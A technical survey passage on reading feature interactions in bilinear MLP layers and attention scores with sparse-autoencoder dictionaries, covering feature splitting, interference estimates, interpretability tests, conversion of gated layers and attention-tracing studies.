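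The unstable features differ individually across seeds, but together they span much the same subspace, and the axes within it seem to vary from one SAE to another. Dooms, Wiggins and colleagues (2026) report a similar contrast for autoencoders with quadratic features in *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds*. Individual features agreed by 15–50% between autoencoders with different sparsity penalties, while the overall subspaces agreed by more than 90% at similar levels of sparsity.

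Changing the axes can completely change what an interaction table seems to show. If another SAE describes the toy layer's input with the layer's two eigenvectors instead of "not" and "bad", its table has self-interactions of 1/2 and −1/2 and no cross-interaction. Both tables give the same output for every input that both SAEs can reconstruct, but the first looks like an AND and the second looks like two separate features with opposite effects. If "not" and "bad" usually occur apart, training should favour the dictionary with separate entries for "not" and "bad", because it needs fewer active features. This advantage is smaller when the two often occur together.

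The 0.65 figure therefore depends on both the layer and the dictionary. Most of the rise during training probably reflects better features, since it closely parallels the results of Ghosh and colleagues. But comparisons between models would be fair only if their SAEs were equally far along in training, and reconstruction error is not enough to show that they are. Barez and colleagues recommend reporting the stability of features across seeds alongside reconstruction, which would help here too.

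### What feature splitting does to an interaction table

Dictionaries also differ in size, and a larger one does more than add missing features. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) moved features between SAEs of different sizes trained on the same layer. Some features from a larger SAE improved a smaller one's reconstruction, so they captured information the smaller one had missed. Others mostly repeated what the smaller one already had in finer detail, a pattern known as *feature splitting*.

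Suppose a "bad" feature splits into "bad weather" and "bad behaviour", which have almost the same decoder direction. Each has nearly the same interaction with "not" as the original did, so one large entry becomes two, or six if "not" also splits into three. The layer's output hardly changes, because usually only one version of each feature is active. If a feature with a self-interaction of 0.48 splits into four near-copies, the result is four self-interactions and six cross-interactions, all close to 0.48. The six cross-interactions would look like strong links between features that may never be active on the same token.

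Features can also merge, as Leask and colleagues illustrate with three colours and three shapes. A small SAE might learn six features, one for each colour and each shape, and use two of them to describe a blue square. A larger SAE can learn a feature for each of the nine combinations and describe the blue square with only one, which is sparser.

Suppose a bilinear layer has an output feature for blue squares. Assume that the six basic directions are orthogonal unit vectors and that the layer multiplies "blue" by "square" with an interaction of c. In the larger dictionary, each decoder direction d is the sum of a colour direction and a shape direction, divided by √2. The values of dᵀQd for each colour and shape pair are as follows.

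| | Six basic features | Nine combined features |
|---|---|---|
| Distinct entries in the table | 21 | 45 |
| Nonzero self-interactions | none | 1, of size c |
| Nonzero cross-interactions | 1, of size c | 8, of size c/2 |
| Entry that matters for a blue square | "blue" with "square" | "blue square" with itself |

With the larger dictionary, the AND no longer appears in any interaction that is ever active. A blue square activates one feature, which drives the output through its squared activation. The eight cross-interactions pair features such as "blue circle" and "red square", which together include both blue and square but don't occur together in this example. The layer still does the same multiplication, but the larger SAE already represents the combination as one feature before the layer's weights enter the formula.

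Whether a table contains ANDs or self-interactions therefore depends partly on the size of the input dictionary. The eigenvalues of Q are c and −c in both cases, so they are worth examining alongside the table.

Leask and colleagues also provide a possible way to undo such merging. They trained a second SAE, which they call a meta-SAE, on the decoder directions of an SAE with 49,152 features. It described each direction as a sum of about four simpler ones, from a dictionary of 2,304. A feature for Einstein, for example, broke down into parts for scientists, Germany and famous people. If d_i = Σ_a m_ia g_a, where the g_a are the simpler directions and the m_ia their weights, then

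t_ij = Σ_a Σ_b m_ia m_jb (g_aᵀQg_b),

so a much smaller table of interactions between the g_a generates the large one. For blue squares, this would recover the single product of "blue" and "square". In practice it would be only approximate, because the meta-SAE explained 55% of the variance in the decoder directions.

It isn't certain that split features are artefacts, either. *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups* (2025) argues that models combine groups of MLP neurons to build specific concepts out of broader ones, and that feature splitting may reflect this rather than a side effect of SAE training. In a bilinear layer, the weights offer a direct check. If a feature splits into two with decoder directions d₁ and d₂, the difference between their interactions with feature j is

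(d₁ − d₂)ᵀQd_j.

If this difference is close to zero for every j and every output feature, "bad weather" and "bad behaviour" have the same effect in the layer, and one can merge their rows without losing information about that layer. If some of the differences are large, the layer's output depends on a distinction that the smaller dictionary did not capture.

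## How sparse and how interpretable the interaction matrices are

An interaction matrix can be simple in three ways. It can have few large entries, so few pairs of features interact strongly. It can have few large eigenvalues, so a low-rank approximation captures most of it. Or it can have few active interactions on any given token, because most input features are off. "Sparse" could describe any of these properties, but a matrix can have one without the others.

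The table below compares three small interaction matrices over four features with orthogonal directions. Every nonzero entry equals 1.

| Which features interact | Output | Nonzero entries, of 16 | Nonzero eigenvalues |
|---|---|---|---|
| each only with itself | z₁² + z₂² + z₃² + z₄² | 4 | 1, 1, 1, 1 |
| every feature with every feature | (z₁ + z₂ + z₃ + z₄)² | 16 | 4 |
| only 1 with 2 | 2z₁z₂ | 2 | 1, −1 |

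The matrix with only self-interactions is sparse, but its eigenvalues are all equal, so no low-rank approximation works well. The matrix in which all features interact has no zeros, yet a single eigenvector describes it completely. The AND between features 1 and 2 is both sparse and low-rank. If only two features are active on a token, at most three of a matrix's ten distinct entries affect the output. That limit comes from the SAE and would be the same for a layer with random weights.

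Training can push sparsity and rank in opposite directions. Pearce and colleagues measured both in their digit classifiers by dividing the square of the summed absolute values by the sum of squares. This measure equals k for k equal nonzero values and gives little weight to values near zero. Adding noise to the training images made the leading eigenvectors depend on fewer pixels but increased the number of important eigenvectors. Weight decay, a penalty on large weights, reduced the number of important eigenvectors but did not make them depend on fewer pixels.

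We can also make any interaction matrix sparse by using its own eigenvectors as the dictionary, because each eigenvector interacts only with itself. Pearce and colleagues listed this as an advantage in the first version of their paper. The sparsity is convenient, but it isn't evidence about what a layer has learned, because the same method works just as well for a random symmetric matrix.

### Billions of entries from three million weights

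The TinyStories layer's complete table has 4.3 billion distinct entries, 2.1 million for each of 2,048 output features. They all come from about 3.1 million weights. There are almost 1,400 entries per weight, so the entries can't vary independently.

The interaction matrix for a single output feature is also severely constrained. Its 2.1 million entries all come from one symmetric 512 × 512 matrix, which has 131,328 distinct numbers. Training therefore can't set the interaction between "not" and "bad" without also changing interactions between other features whose directions overlap with theirs.

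On any one token, 465 of an output feature's entries matter, or about one in 4,500. If we also count only the 30 active output features, 13,950 of the 4.3 billion entries remain, roughly three in a million. Pearce and colleagues suggest studying the statistics of these active interactions, but their published histogram does not separate them from the rest. Active interactions could be larger than average if the layer mostly combines features that occur together, or smaller if training has suppressed interference where it would do damage.

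The mismatch is much worse in larger models. Tarasov and colleagues use the example of a bilinear layer with the dimensions of Llama 3 8B. With dictionaries of 131,000 features on both sides, the table for that layer would have about 1.1 quadrillion distinct entries, more than 6 million per weight.

### How much interference to expect

Two random directions in d dimensions are nearly, but not exactly, orthogonal. *Computing ANDs in bilinear layers* gives the standard deviation of their dot product as about 1/√d, which is 0.044 for 512 dimensions. We can use this to estimate the interference that a single real interaction causes.

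Suppose an output feature computes only an AND between two input features with orthogonal unit directions p and q, so that Q = c(pqᵀ + qpᵀ). The interaction between any two features i and j is then

t_ij = c[(p·d_i)(q·d_j) + (q·d_i)(p·d_j)].

For p and q, this is c. If i is p and j is an unrelated feature, it reduces to c(q·d_j), which is typically c/√d. If both features are unrelated to the AND, each product is about 1/d, and the sum of the products has a standard deviation of √2/d. The table uses c = 0.64, the average size of the two outlying eigenvalues in the negation circuit.

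| Pair of different features | Number of pairs | Typical size | With c = 0.64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| p with q | 1 | c | 0.64 |
| p or q with an unrelated feature | 4,092 | c/√d | 0.028 |
| two unrelated features | 2.1 million | √2 c/d | 0.0018 |

One real interaction therefore produces about 4,000 spurious ones of around 0.03, the largest of which should be about 0.10. The standard deviation of all cross-interactions for the negation feature is only 0.004. An entry can be seven or even 25 times that size just because one of its features takes part in a real AND and the other happens to overlap with the first feature's partner. The puzzling "body parts" feature among the strongest interactions in the negation circuit could be an example.

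The small entries also matter in total. If 30 features each have activation 1 and the interactions between them have random signs and a standard deviation of 0.004, their contributions to the score sum to a random total with a standard deviation of about 0.17. That is almost half the 0.4 contributed by a strong pair with an entry of 0.2, so reading only the strong entries can miss a sizable part of the score.

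*Computing ANDs in bilinear layers* estimates the noise from a related problem on the output side, where each pair of input features writes its own direction into the layer's output and these directions overlap too. With ℓ active features, d dimensions and random weights, the noise in reading off one AND of strength 1 is about ℓ/√d. For 5 active features and 1,000 dimensions, this is a tolerable 0.16. For 30 active features and 512 dimensions, it would be 1.3, which is larger than the signal. A layer with random weights could not compute clean ANDs at the sparsity of the TinyStories SAEs, so a trained layer has to do better, for instance by reducing interference between features that are often active together.

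However, the directions in real dictionaries are not random. By the same formula, about one in 10¹¹ pairs of random directions in 512 dimensions would have a cosine similarity above 0.3 in absolute value. The two negation features have a cosine similarity of −0.975, and split features can be nearly identical. Related features therefore interfere far more than the estimate suggests.

Some of that overlap is useful. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) shows that when features are strongly correlated, interference can align with the signal instead of opposing it. For example, if "nasty" overlaps with "bad" because the two words appear in similar stories, the layer will give "not" and "nasty" much the same interaction as "not" and "bad", and the result will usually be correct. It would be hard to say whether the model uses the interaction between "not" and "nasty" or whether it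 is only a by-product of the overlap.

### The negation feature against a random matrix

Pearce and colleagues plot a histogram of the interactions and the eigenvalues for the negation feature, next to the eigenvalues of a random symmetric matrix with Gaussian entries of the same spread. The eigenvalues 0.62 and −0.66 stand out from the rest, and we can use the standard deviation of 0.004 to estimate by how much.

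The estimate assumes that the entries of Q have the same spread as the cross-interactions between features. This is true on average if the decoder directions are distributed evenly over the 512 dimensions. For random unit vectors, d_iᵀQd_j has the same mean square as the entries of Q, which is the sum of the squared entries divided by 512².

Almost all eigenvalues of a large random symmetric matrix with n rows and entries of standard deviation σ lie between −2σ√n and 2σ√n. With σ = 0.004 and n = 512, the limits are ±0.18. The two outliers are about three and a half times as far from zero as these limits, so chance can't explain them.

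The squared eigenvalues and the squared entries have the same sum, 512² × 0.004², or about 4.2. The two outliers contribute 0.62² + 0.66² = 0.82, roughly a fifth of the total. In the random matrix, the two largest eigenvalues would contribute less than 2%. It seems plausible that the decoder directions lie disproportionately along the directions in which Q is strong, because the SAE learned them from real inputs. If so, Q's own entries are smaller than 0.004 and the outliers' share is larger.

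The matrix has two clear outlier eigenvalues, but by this estimate it is not close to rank two, because the other eigenvalues account for four fifths of the squared weight. If the rest of the matrix resembles a random one, the measure used for the digit classifiers would still give more than 300 important eigenvalues out of 512.

That makes the earlier correlations more surprising. If inputs were Gaussian and spread evenly in all directions, the output from two eigenvectors with a fifth of the squared weight would have a correlation of about √0.2, or 0.44, with the full output. The measured correlation with the feature's activation was 0.66, and 0.76 at large activations. The real inputs probably point along the two outlying eigenvectors much more often than they would by chance. If so, the layer's behaviour on real text is closer to low-rank than its weights are, which could not be learned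 from the weights alone.

### Separating real interactions from interference

Researchers have studied interference most directly in networks without bilinear layers, where each matrix entry connects one feature to another instead of a pair of features to an output. *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025) points out that finding the correct features does not remove interference. If features share dimensions, the weights between them do too, and writing out those weights feature by feature produces connections that serve no purpose in the model.

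Interference weights have two proposed definitions. The first is the difference between the observed weight and the one an ideal, uncompressed model would have. The second is a weight whose removal lowers the loss or leaves it unchanged. These definitions can disagree. For example, the useful overlap between "bad" and "nasty" might count as interference under the first and as a real weight under the second.

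In their simplest model, which compresses 100 features into 20 dimensions, the real weights were clearly positive in two training runs with different random seeds, while the interference weights in the two runs were unrelated. A harder model, with 128 features in 16 dimensions, behaved more like a language model. Its real and interference weights overlapped in size, so no cut-off could separate them. Comparing seeds might still help with bilinear tables, but it would require matching all three features of every interaction across two separately trained models.

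*Matryoshka attribution* (2026) tests several ranking methods on the same type of toy model. One variant of integrated gradients was best at finding the weights known to be important. The paper's own method, which learns the ranking, did best on loss after the lower-ranked weights were deleted, and at some settings the pruned model had a lower loss than the full one. The best method for finding the intended circuit may therefore not be the best for preserving or improving behaviour.

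The newest measurement in a trained language model is in Turner, Wu and Batson's *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (2026). Their one-layer transformer has a ReLU MLP and 2.9 million parameters. They replaced the MLP with a transcoder and wrote out every connection between tokens, positions, features and outputs, which gave about 331 million "virtual weights". They estimated each weight's *effectiveness*, or how much it changes the model's predictions on real text. For a sample of weights, they also measured *helpfulness*, the rise in loss when they removed the weight.

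The strongest direct connection from the token "IN" to a next token was to "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. This connection is harmful whenever it has any effect, but other parts of the model mostly outweigh it. For a feature active on Chinese text, the largest weights were to plausible Chinese characters and were helpful. Helpful and harmful weights occurred at every size, so large weights were not reliably useful, although the most effective weights almost always were.

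Removing the least effective 70% of the virtual weights raised the loss by only about 0.01 nats, and removing 85% raised it by 0.07. But performance was much worse when only 1% of the weights were left, which is about as many as the original model had parameters. Nearly half of the sampled weights were helpful on average, so Turner and colleagues doubt that a better way of ranking the weights would make the model much sparser. They think choosing better features is more promising.

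The same filter would be easy to adapt to a bilinear layer. A cross-interaction adds 2t_ij z_i z_j to the score, so its average squared contribution is 4t_ij² times the average of z_i² z_j². Pairs of features that are never active together get zero, however large their entries. The filter would probably remove most of the table's entries, including many of the spurious links between split features. It requires a pass over a dataset, which computing the table did not.

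Keeping only 1% of the interactions in the TinyStories layer's table would still leave 43 million to read, about 14 times the number of weights in the layer.

### Whether the large entries make sense

The clearest success did not require an SAE. In the first version of their paper, Pearce and colleagues trained a one-layer TinyStories model without normalisation and used its 4,096 tokens as the dictionary. The MLP's input in this model is the sum of the current token's vector and the vectors that the attention heads add from earlier tokens. When an earlier token A and the current token B interact to make a token C more likely, the interaction is called a *skip-trigram*, because any amount of text can lie between A and B.

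With the quotation mark as the output, 99 of the 100 strongest interactions in one attention head paired an earlier verb of speech with a current comma or colon. The strongest were "saying", "shouts" and "say", each paired with a comma, as in a sentence about to open a quotation. Each head has 16.8 million possible token pairs. Even if the vocabulary contained 200 forms of speech verbs, only 400 of those pairs would fit the pattern, so the result is not due to chance.

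It is also a favourable case because tokens need no labels, whereas an SAE feature needs one that may be wrong. Predicting a quotation mark in children's stories is also an unusually regular task. A second head, which mostly closes quotations, had less tidy interactions. The strongest paired an earlier quotation mark with punctuation, but nine of the top 20 involved current words such as "say", "because" and "wasn". Even if the top 100 interactions are easy to interpret, that does not show how much of the output they explain.

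In the same model, Pearce and colleagues also looked at how each token interacts with itself to predict the next one. They found good completions, such as "capt" followed by "ured", but also strange pairs with high values. They suspected that noise or the limited rank of the interaction matrices caused these. Interference could explain them, since the model represents 4,096 tokens in far fewer dimensions.

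Low rank does not guarantee that the directions mean anything, either. Pearce and colleagues give the example of digit images in which every digit occupies only one quadrant. They would expect a single eigenvector to contain four unrelated patterns, one per quadrant. The algebra shows why. An eigenvector along p + q contributes

(p·x + q·x)² = (p·x)² + (q·x)² + 2(p·x)(q·x).

If the two patterns never occur together, the last term is always zero, and one eigenvector can detect both. An interaction table would still contain a large cross-interaction between p and q. Any given feature is rare in language, so there are many opportunities for this kind of sharing. Pearce and colleagues later added that when a matrix has many large eigenvalues, requiring the eigenvectors to be orthogonal may also make them harder to interpret.

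For SAE features, there seems to be no published figure comparable to 99 out of 100. The negation circuit has 15 interactions that mostly make sense, but Pearce and colleagues selected that circuit. The survey of three language models measured how well eigenvectors predict activations, not whether people could understand the eigenvectors.

### A held-out test for single weights

One could get such a figure by borrowing a method developed for *weight-sparse transformers*, which are trained so that most weights are exactly zero. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) introduced these models for language. Sparser weights made the circuits more interpretable but the models less capable, and it remained difficult to scale the models beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping them interpretable.

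Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, tested whether a short description could predict when a single MLP weight matters. For each sampled weight, the procedure was:

1. Set the weight to zero and find the tokens where the model's predictions change most.
2. Show those contexts to a language model, which writes up to 100 candidate descriptions as small Python functions. One function might return true on the tokens "import" and "from".
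3. Restore the weight only where the function returns true, and measure how much of the lost performance comes back. Then restore it only everywhere else.
4. Pass the description if the first restoration recovers at least 75% of the loss and the second at most 25%. The function may return true on no more than half of all tokens.
5. Repeat the scoring on text that the language model did not see.

The last step mattered a lot. The strictest version used ten new texts and required the average score to pass reliably.

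| Model | Same text | One new text | Ten new texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight-sparse model of Python code | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Weight-sparse model of simple stories | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Dense model of simple stories | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70M (dense) | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

On the text used to write the descriptions, 12% of Pythia's weights seemed interpretable, but almost none passed the strict test. Labeling interactions from a few story excerpts can likewise overestimate how interpretable they are. In the sparse models, about a quarter of the weights with large effects passed the strict test, so the overall rates partly reflect how many weights have very little effect.

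The rates also depend on which descriptions are allowed. One weight helped determine whether a string of code should end. Its best description scored −0.98 when the function could use only the current token, and 0.83 when it could also use the previous eight. Changing the language model that wrote the descriptions moved the rates by up to 30 percentage points, though the order of the four models stayed the same. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim note that their test concerns when a weight matters, not what it computes. An interpretable description may also be incomplete in other ways. According to Turner and colleagues, a replication by Drori found that small, readable circuits in weight-sparse models could misrepresent what the model does.

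A feature interaction multiplies two activations and adds the result to a score, but it is unclear whether the labels of the three features predict where that product matters. To test this, one could remove the product from the layer's output, record which predictions change, and check on new text whether a description based only on the labels identifies the tokens where predictions change. The sample should include random active interactions as well as the strongest ones. Many single interactions may have effects too small to measure, in which case it would make sense to remove similar ones in groups.

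### Exact weights are not yet readable models

As of 2026, Logan Riggs, who works on transformers whose attention layers are also bilinear, could not yet interpret such a model at the size of GPT-2 small. Riggs found even one language task and some toy algorithms very hard to reverse-engineer. The smaller FineWeb model in the eigenvector survey is about that size, and two eigenvectors predicted most of the output features in its sampled layer fairly well. The models differ in their attention layers, but it seems that many good low-rank approximations are not enough to understand the whole model.

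Some questions can be answered without reading the interactions, such as whether two models of this kind compute the same function. *When Are Two Networks the Same?* (Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues, including Riggs, 2026) compares models through the cosine similarity of their full weight tensors, after removing the parts that cannot affect the output, such as the antisymmetric part of Q. The similarity is then 1 exactly when the two models compute the same function up to a positive factor. An efficient layer-by-layer calculation avoids storing the enormous tensors.

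In one experiment, an image classifier was trained to label any house-number photo containing a small black diamond as a 9. Tests on ordinary images missed the change because the classifier still behaved normally on them. The tensor similarity dropped and indicated which class was under attack, although nobody had identified any interaction responsible for the change.

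## Applying the method to models that were not trained with bilinear layers

Almost no widely used language model has bilinear MLP layers. Most recent ones use SwiGLU or a similar gated layer, and many older ones use ReLU or a smooth version of it. To measure feature interactions in such a model, researchers can either fine-tune it until its MLP layers are bilinear or leave it unchanged and fit a quadratic function to a layer. Attention needs neither step because the score an attention head computes for a pair of tokens is already bilinear.

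### Fine-tuning the gate away

A SwiGLU layer passes one of its two linear maps through the Swish function,

Swish_β(y) = y · sigmoid(βy),

where the sigmoid rises from 0 to 1 and equals 1/2 at zero. Most models use β = 1. At β = 0 the sigmoid is 1/2 for every input, so the function is simply y/2 and the layer computes ½P((Wx) ⊙ (Vx)). P can absorb the factor of ½, which leaves an ordinary bilinear layer.

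| Input to Swish | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.76 | 1.46 | 1 |
| −2 | −0.24 | −0.54 | −1 |

The output falls by 0.76 in both rows, but the gate's role changes only for negative inputs. A strongly negative gate nearly turns its hidden unit off at β = 1, but at β = 0 it reverses the sign of the other factor at full strength. A model that relies on units being off would probably break if β dropped to 0 at once, so Pearce and colleagues lowered β gradually while training continued.

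They tried this on TinyLlama-1.1B, which was pretrained on 3 trillion tokens. They lowered β linearly from 1 to 0 over 120 million tokens of web text, then trained for another 280 million tokens with β at 0. Because this text differed from TinyLlama's original training data, they compared the result with a copy trained on the same text without changing β. The converted model's loss was about 0.05 higher, or about 5% higher perplexity if the loss is in nats.

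A better conversion is probably possible, because the gap was still shrinking and Pearce and colleagues had tried only one schedule on one GPU. The 400 million tokens are about 0.013% of the pretraining text. Their TinyStories models with bilinear and SwiGLU layers differed by only 0.016 when trained from scratch, though on much easier text.

The algebra of the earlier sections applies exactly to the converted model, with the same caveats about SAE errors and normalisation. It is unknown how well the resulting interactions describe the original TinyLlama. Two models with similar losses can compute their predictions differently, and 400 million tokens of training without gates might have moved some computations to other units or layers. Pearce and colleagues report only the converted model's loss and did not train SAEs on it.

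One could check whether the converted model's table also describes the original model by running the same SAEs on both. If the same features are active on the same tokens, double differences measured in the original should roughly match the table. This check is unnecessary for someone who plans to use the converted model in place of the original, since the table already describes the converted model.

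### Fitting a quadratic to an existing layer

Belrose and Rigg (2025), in *Converting MLPs into Polynomials in Closed Form*, leave the trained weights unchanged. They approximate the layer f with the quadratic function g that minimises the expected value of ‖f(x) − g(x)‖² over Gaussian inputs x. They chose a Gaussian because it assumes nothing about the inputs beyond their means and covariances, so the fit can't pick up quirks of a particular dataset.

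A single ReLU unit shows what the fit does. If its input y is Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the best quadratic is

ReLU(y) ≈ 0.20 + 0.50y + 0.20y².

This quadratic explains 97% of the variance in the unit's output, while the best straight line explains 73%. Substituting y = w·x turns the last term into 0.20(w·x)², whose interaction matrix is 0.20wwᵀ. Summing these matrices over the hidden units, each weighted by its unit's effect on an output direction, gives a matrix Q for the layer. Multiplying Q by decoder directions gives feature interactions as before.

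For a whole layer, Belrose and Rigg treat every product x_k x_l as an additional input and solve a linear regression. The regression needs averages such as E[φ(y)x_k x_l], where φ is the activation function and y is a hidden unit's input. To calculate them, they split each x_k into a part that y predicts and a remainder, x_k = a_k + b_k y + ε_k. For Gaussian inputs the remainders are independent of y, so

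E[φ(y)x_k x_l] = b_k b_l E[φ(y)y²] + (a_k b_l + a_l b_k)E[φ(y)y] + (a_k a_l + Cov(ε_k, ε_l))E[φ(y)].

(The printed formula multiplies a_k a_l by the covariance instead of adding the two.) Each average on the right involves only one variable and has a known formula for ReLU and for GELU, a common smooth alternative.

The fitted coefficients describe the quadratic exactly, but they average over interactions that change with context in the original layer. For example, the ReLU unit at the start of this reference had an input of 2A − 3B + 4C. Its double difference for A and B was −2 without C and 0 with C at full strength. If the three activations were independent Gaussians with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the fitted quadratic would have a coefficient of −0.44 on the product of A and B, whatever the value of C.

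#### How good the fit is

Belrose and Rigg tested the method on a digit classifier with one hidden layer of ReLU units. The quadratic explained over 95% of the variance in the classifier's outputs on synthetic images, which were drawn from a mixture of Gaussians matched to the ten digit classes. People find these images hard to tell from real digits.

The closed-form calculation supplied only a starting point for the quadratic. An image of 784 pixels has about 308,000 distinct products of pixels, so the covariance matrix for the regression would have about 95 billion entries. The calculation therefore used the much simpler case of independent, standard Gaussian pixels, and gradient descent on the synthetic images then adjusted the result.

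The best linear fit to the classifier began to get sharply worse somewhere between training steps 500 and 1,000, and kept worsening until about step 4,000. The quadratic fit stayed about equally good over that period, which suggests that the network was learning mostly pairwise structure. The leading eigenvector for the digit 3 came to look like a 3 during training, then developed visual artefacts as the network overfitted.

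Belrose and Rigg also used the fit to attack the original network by removing from every image the input directions that mattered most to the linear coefficients. Removing four directions cut the ReLU network's accuracy to below 50%, and removing all ten cut it to roughly chance, although a person could still read the digits. This is strong evidence that the linear coefficients describe something the network uses, but the attack does not involve the quadratic coefficients, which contain the interactions.

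#### What to expect in a language model

Belrose and Rigg left transformers to future work, and the quadratic will probably fit them less well. SAE features are usually inactive but occasionally strongly active, so the most interesting inputs lie far from the centre of a Gaussian, where the quadratic is least accurate. In the ReLU example, the quadratic gives 2.7 when y is −5, while the true value is 0.

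Gated layers are also harder to fit. The method covers them, and for SwiGLU it has a simple connection to fine-tuning. Swish(y) equals y/2 plus a function that has the same value at y and −y. A SwiGLU unit without biases, Swish(v·x)(w·x), is therefore

½(v·x)(w·x) + a remainder that changes sign when x does.

If the inputs are distributed symmetrically around zero, a quadratic fit can capture the remainder only through linear terms, because products of two inputs do not change sign when all the inputs are negated. The fitted interactions are then exactly those obtained by setting β to 0 and leaving the original weights unchanged.

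The best quadratic explains about 82% of the variance for a single unit whose two factors are independent standard Gaussians, compared with 97% for the ReLU unit. Fine-tuning starts from the same interactions and changes the weights to compensate for what the layer has lost. In real models the average input is not zero, so the remainder can also contribute to the fitted interactions.

### Attention scores are already bilinear

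An attention head has to decide how much information the current token should take from each token it can see. It multiplies the current token's vector x_q by a matrix W_Q to get a *query*, and each visible token's vector x_k by a matrix W_K to get a *key*. The attention score for a pair of tokens is the dot product of query and key, divided by the square root of their length h:

score = (W_Q x_q)ᵀ(W_K x_k)/√h = x_qᵀMx_k/√h, with M = W_QᵀW_K.

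A softmax then turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1. There is no activation function before the softmax, so each score is bilinear in the two vectors.

Now describe both vectors with the same SAE, which has decoder directions d_i and an offset b. Let z_i be the activations at the current token, z′_j the activations at the other token, and e_q and e_k the reconstruction errors. Substituting x_q = b + Σ_i z_i d_i + e_q and x_k = b + Σ_j z′_j d_j + e_k gives

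score = Σ_i Σ_j z_i z′_j m_ij + terms that contain an offset or an error, with m_ij = d_iᵀMd_j/√h.

The entry m_ij is the amount that feature i at the current token and feature j at the other token together add to the score when each has activation 1. The method doesn't need an output dictionary here because the score is already a single number.

The matrix of these entries need not be symmetric, because the two vectors in attention belong to different tokens. In a bilinear MLP layer, the same vector appears on both sides of Q, so the antisymmetric part cancels. For example, let M have rows (0, 1) and (0, 0), and let "pronoun" and "name" have directions (1, 0) and (0, 1). Ignoring the division by √h, a pronoun attending to a name gets a score of 1, and a name attending to a pronoun gets 0. Averaging M with its transpose would wrongly give 1/2 in both cases. Each ordered pair of features has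 its own entry, so there is no factor of two. A dictionary of 16,384 features has 268 million such pairs for every head.

Adding the same amount to all of a token's attention scores doesn't change the softmax output. A query-side feature multiplied by the key-side offset adds the same amount to each score, so it has no effect on where the head attends. The query-side offset multiplied by a key-side feature makes the head attend more to certain tokens, whatever the current token is.

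The formula holds for the simplest form of attention. Many models use rotary position embeddings, which rotate queries and keys by an angle that depends on their positions, so M changes with the distance between the two tokens. If the SAE describes the residual stream before normalisation, the scale of each token's vector also affects the score. A token with a high score can still receive little attention if another token scores higher.

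#### Which pairs matter

Most of the 268 million entries will not be zero. *Decomposing the QK circuit with Bilinear Sparse Dictionary Learning* argues that most query-side features do not matter to most key-side features, and that their small interactions are noise with little effect on attention after the softmax. It therefore uses a mask to keep only a sparse set of feature pairs.

*Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (Lee, Belinkov and colleagues, 2026) examines this interference in a setting where the correct features are known. Lee and colleagues trained single attention heads to find the one token out of 16 whose two hidden variables matched those of a query token. When the head had enough dimensions for both variables, each component interacted almost entirely with its own counterpart. When it had too few, strong interactions also appeared between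 components that were not counterparts. Most of the heads still solved the task 99% of the time. Lee and colleagues suggest that the softmax makes such compression possible because it gives most of the attention to the token with the highest score.

Their own method needs no SAE. It compares how queries and keys vary together when a chosen property matches and when it does not, which isolates the directions that carry that property. They applied it to Llama 3.1-8B and Qwen 3-4B, where it also shows how much of an attention score the chosen properties leave unexplained. But a researcher has to choose the properties in advance, whereas an SAE learns a dictionary of features without that choice.

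#### Tracing attention in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, used the formula to explain individual predictions of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. For a chosen head and pair of tokens, they calculated every term z_i z′_j m_ij, together with the offset and error terms, and ranked them by size.

One prompt mentions visiting Aunt Sally and later stops after the word "Aunt", and the model continues with "Sally". Earlier methods showed that attention copied the name from its first appearance, but not why the heads attended there. The interactions suggest that the heads attend both to names in general and specifically to names of aunts or uncles. Kamath and colleagues then removed the "name of aunt or uncle" features only from the keys of the relevant heads, and the model predicted generic aunt names instead of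 copying "Sally". They had to intervene on roughly 3–10% of all heads, apparently because later heads compensated when earlier ones stopped attending to the name.

With "Aunt Mary Sue", two interactions contributed separately. A "Mary" feature on the query side interacted with a feature for the token after "Mary", and "name of aunt or uncle" features interacted with each other. The cross terms between these two pairs were weak, so even this small part of the table has rank at least 2.

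In another case, the model judges whether a banana is yellow. The interaction between "yellow" and "banana" raises the scores of heads that push the answer towards "Yes" and lowers the scores of heads that push it towards "No". The interaction between "red" and "banana" does the reverse. Increasing a "red" feature and reducing a "yellow" one in these heads' queries changed the model's answer from "Yes" to "No". The eigenvalues of M also tended to be positive in the "Yes" heads and negative in the "No" heads, so part of this difference is visible without any features.

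In *HeadVis*, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) made the same calculation available interactively and studied heads over a much wider range of text. One head seemed to connect places that do not belong together. In 185 sentences that each listed five cities as belonging to one country, when one was in fact foreign, the country's name attended most to the foreign city 98% of the time. In the residual stream, countries and their own cities had an average cosine similarity of 0.17. After the head's query and key weights were applied, the average was −0.47, compared with 0.01 for cities elsewhere. So the overlap between two feature directions can have the opposite sign from their interaction.

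Their results also show that a list of strong pairs can be incomplete. In another head, the top interactions connected the two tokens of a year, such as "1" and "776". When Luger and colleagues tried every year, the head attended strongly only up to 1986, although the top pairs suggested a rule covering 1000 to 1999. They also note that looking at one pair of tokens at a time can't reveal logic that depends on competition, such as attending to A if it is present and otherwise to B.

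Such calculations now also cover models from outside Anthropic. The interpretability site Neuronpedia lists the strongest pairs of query and key features for attention units in a replacement model of Qwen3-1.7B.

### A weight-based account of Gemma-2-9B

The work on Claude described so far starts from particular prompts. Liu and Deng instead calculated scores for whole SAE dictionaries from the weights of Gemma-2-9B, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. None of these models has bilinear MLP layers.

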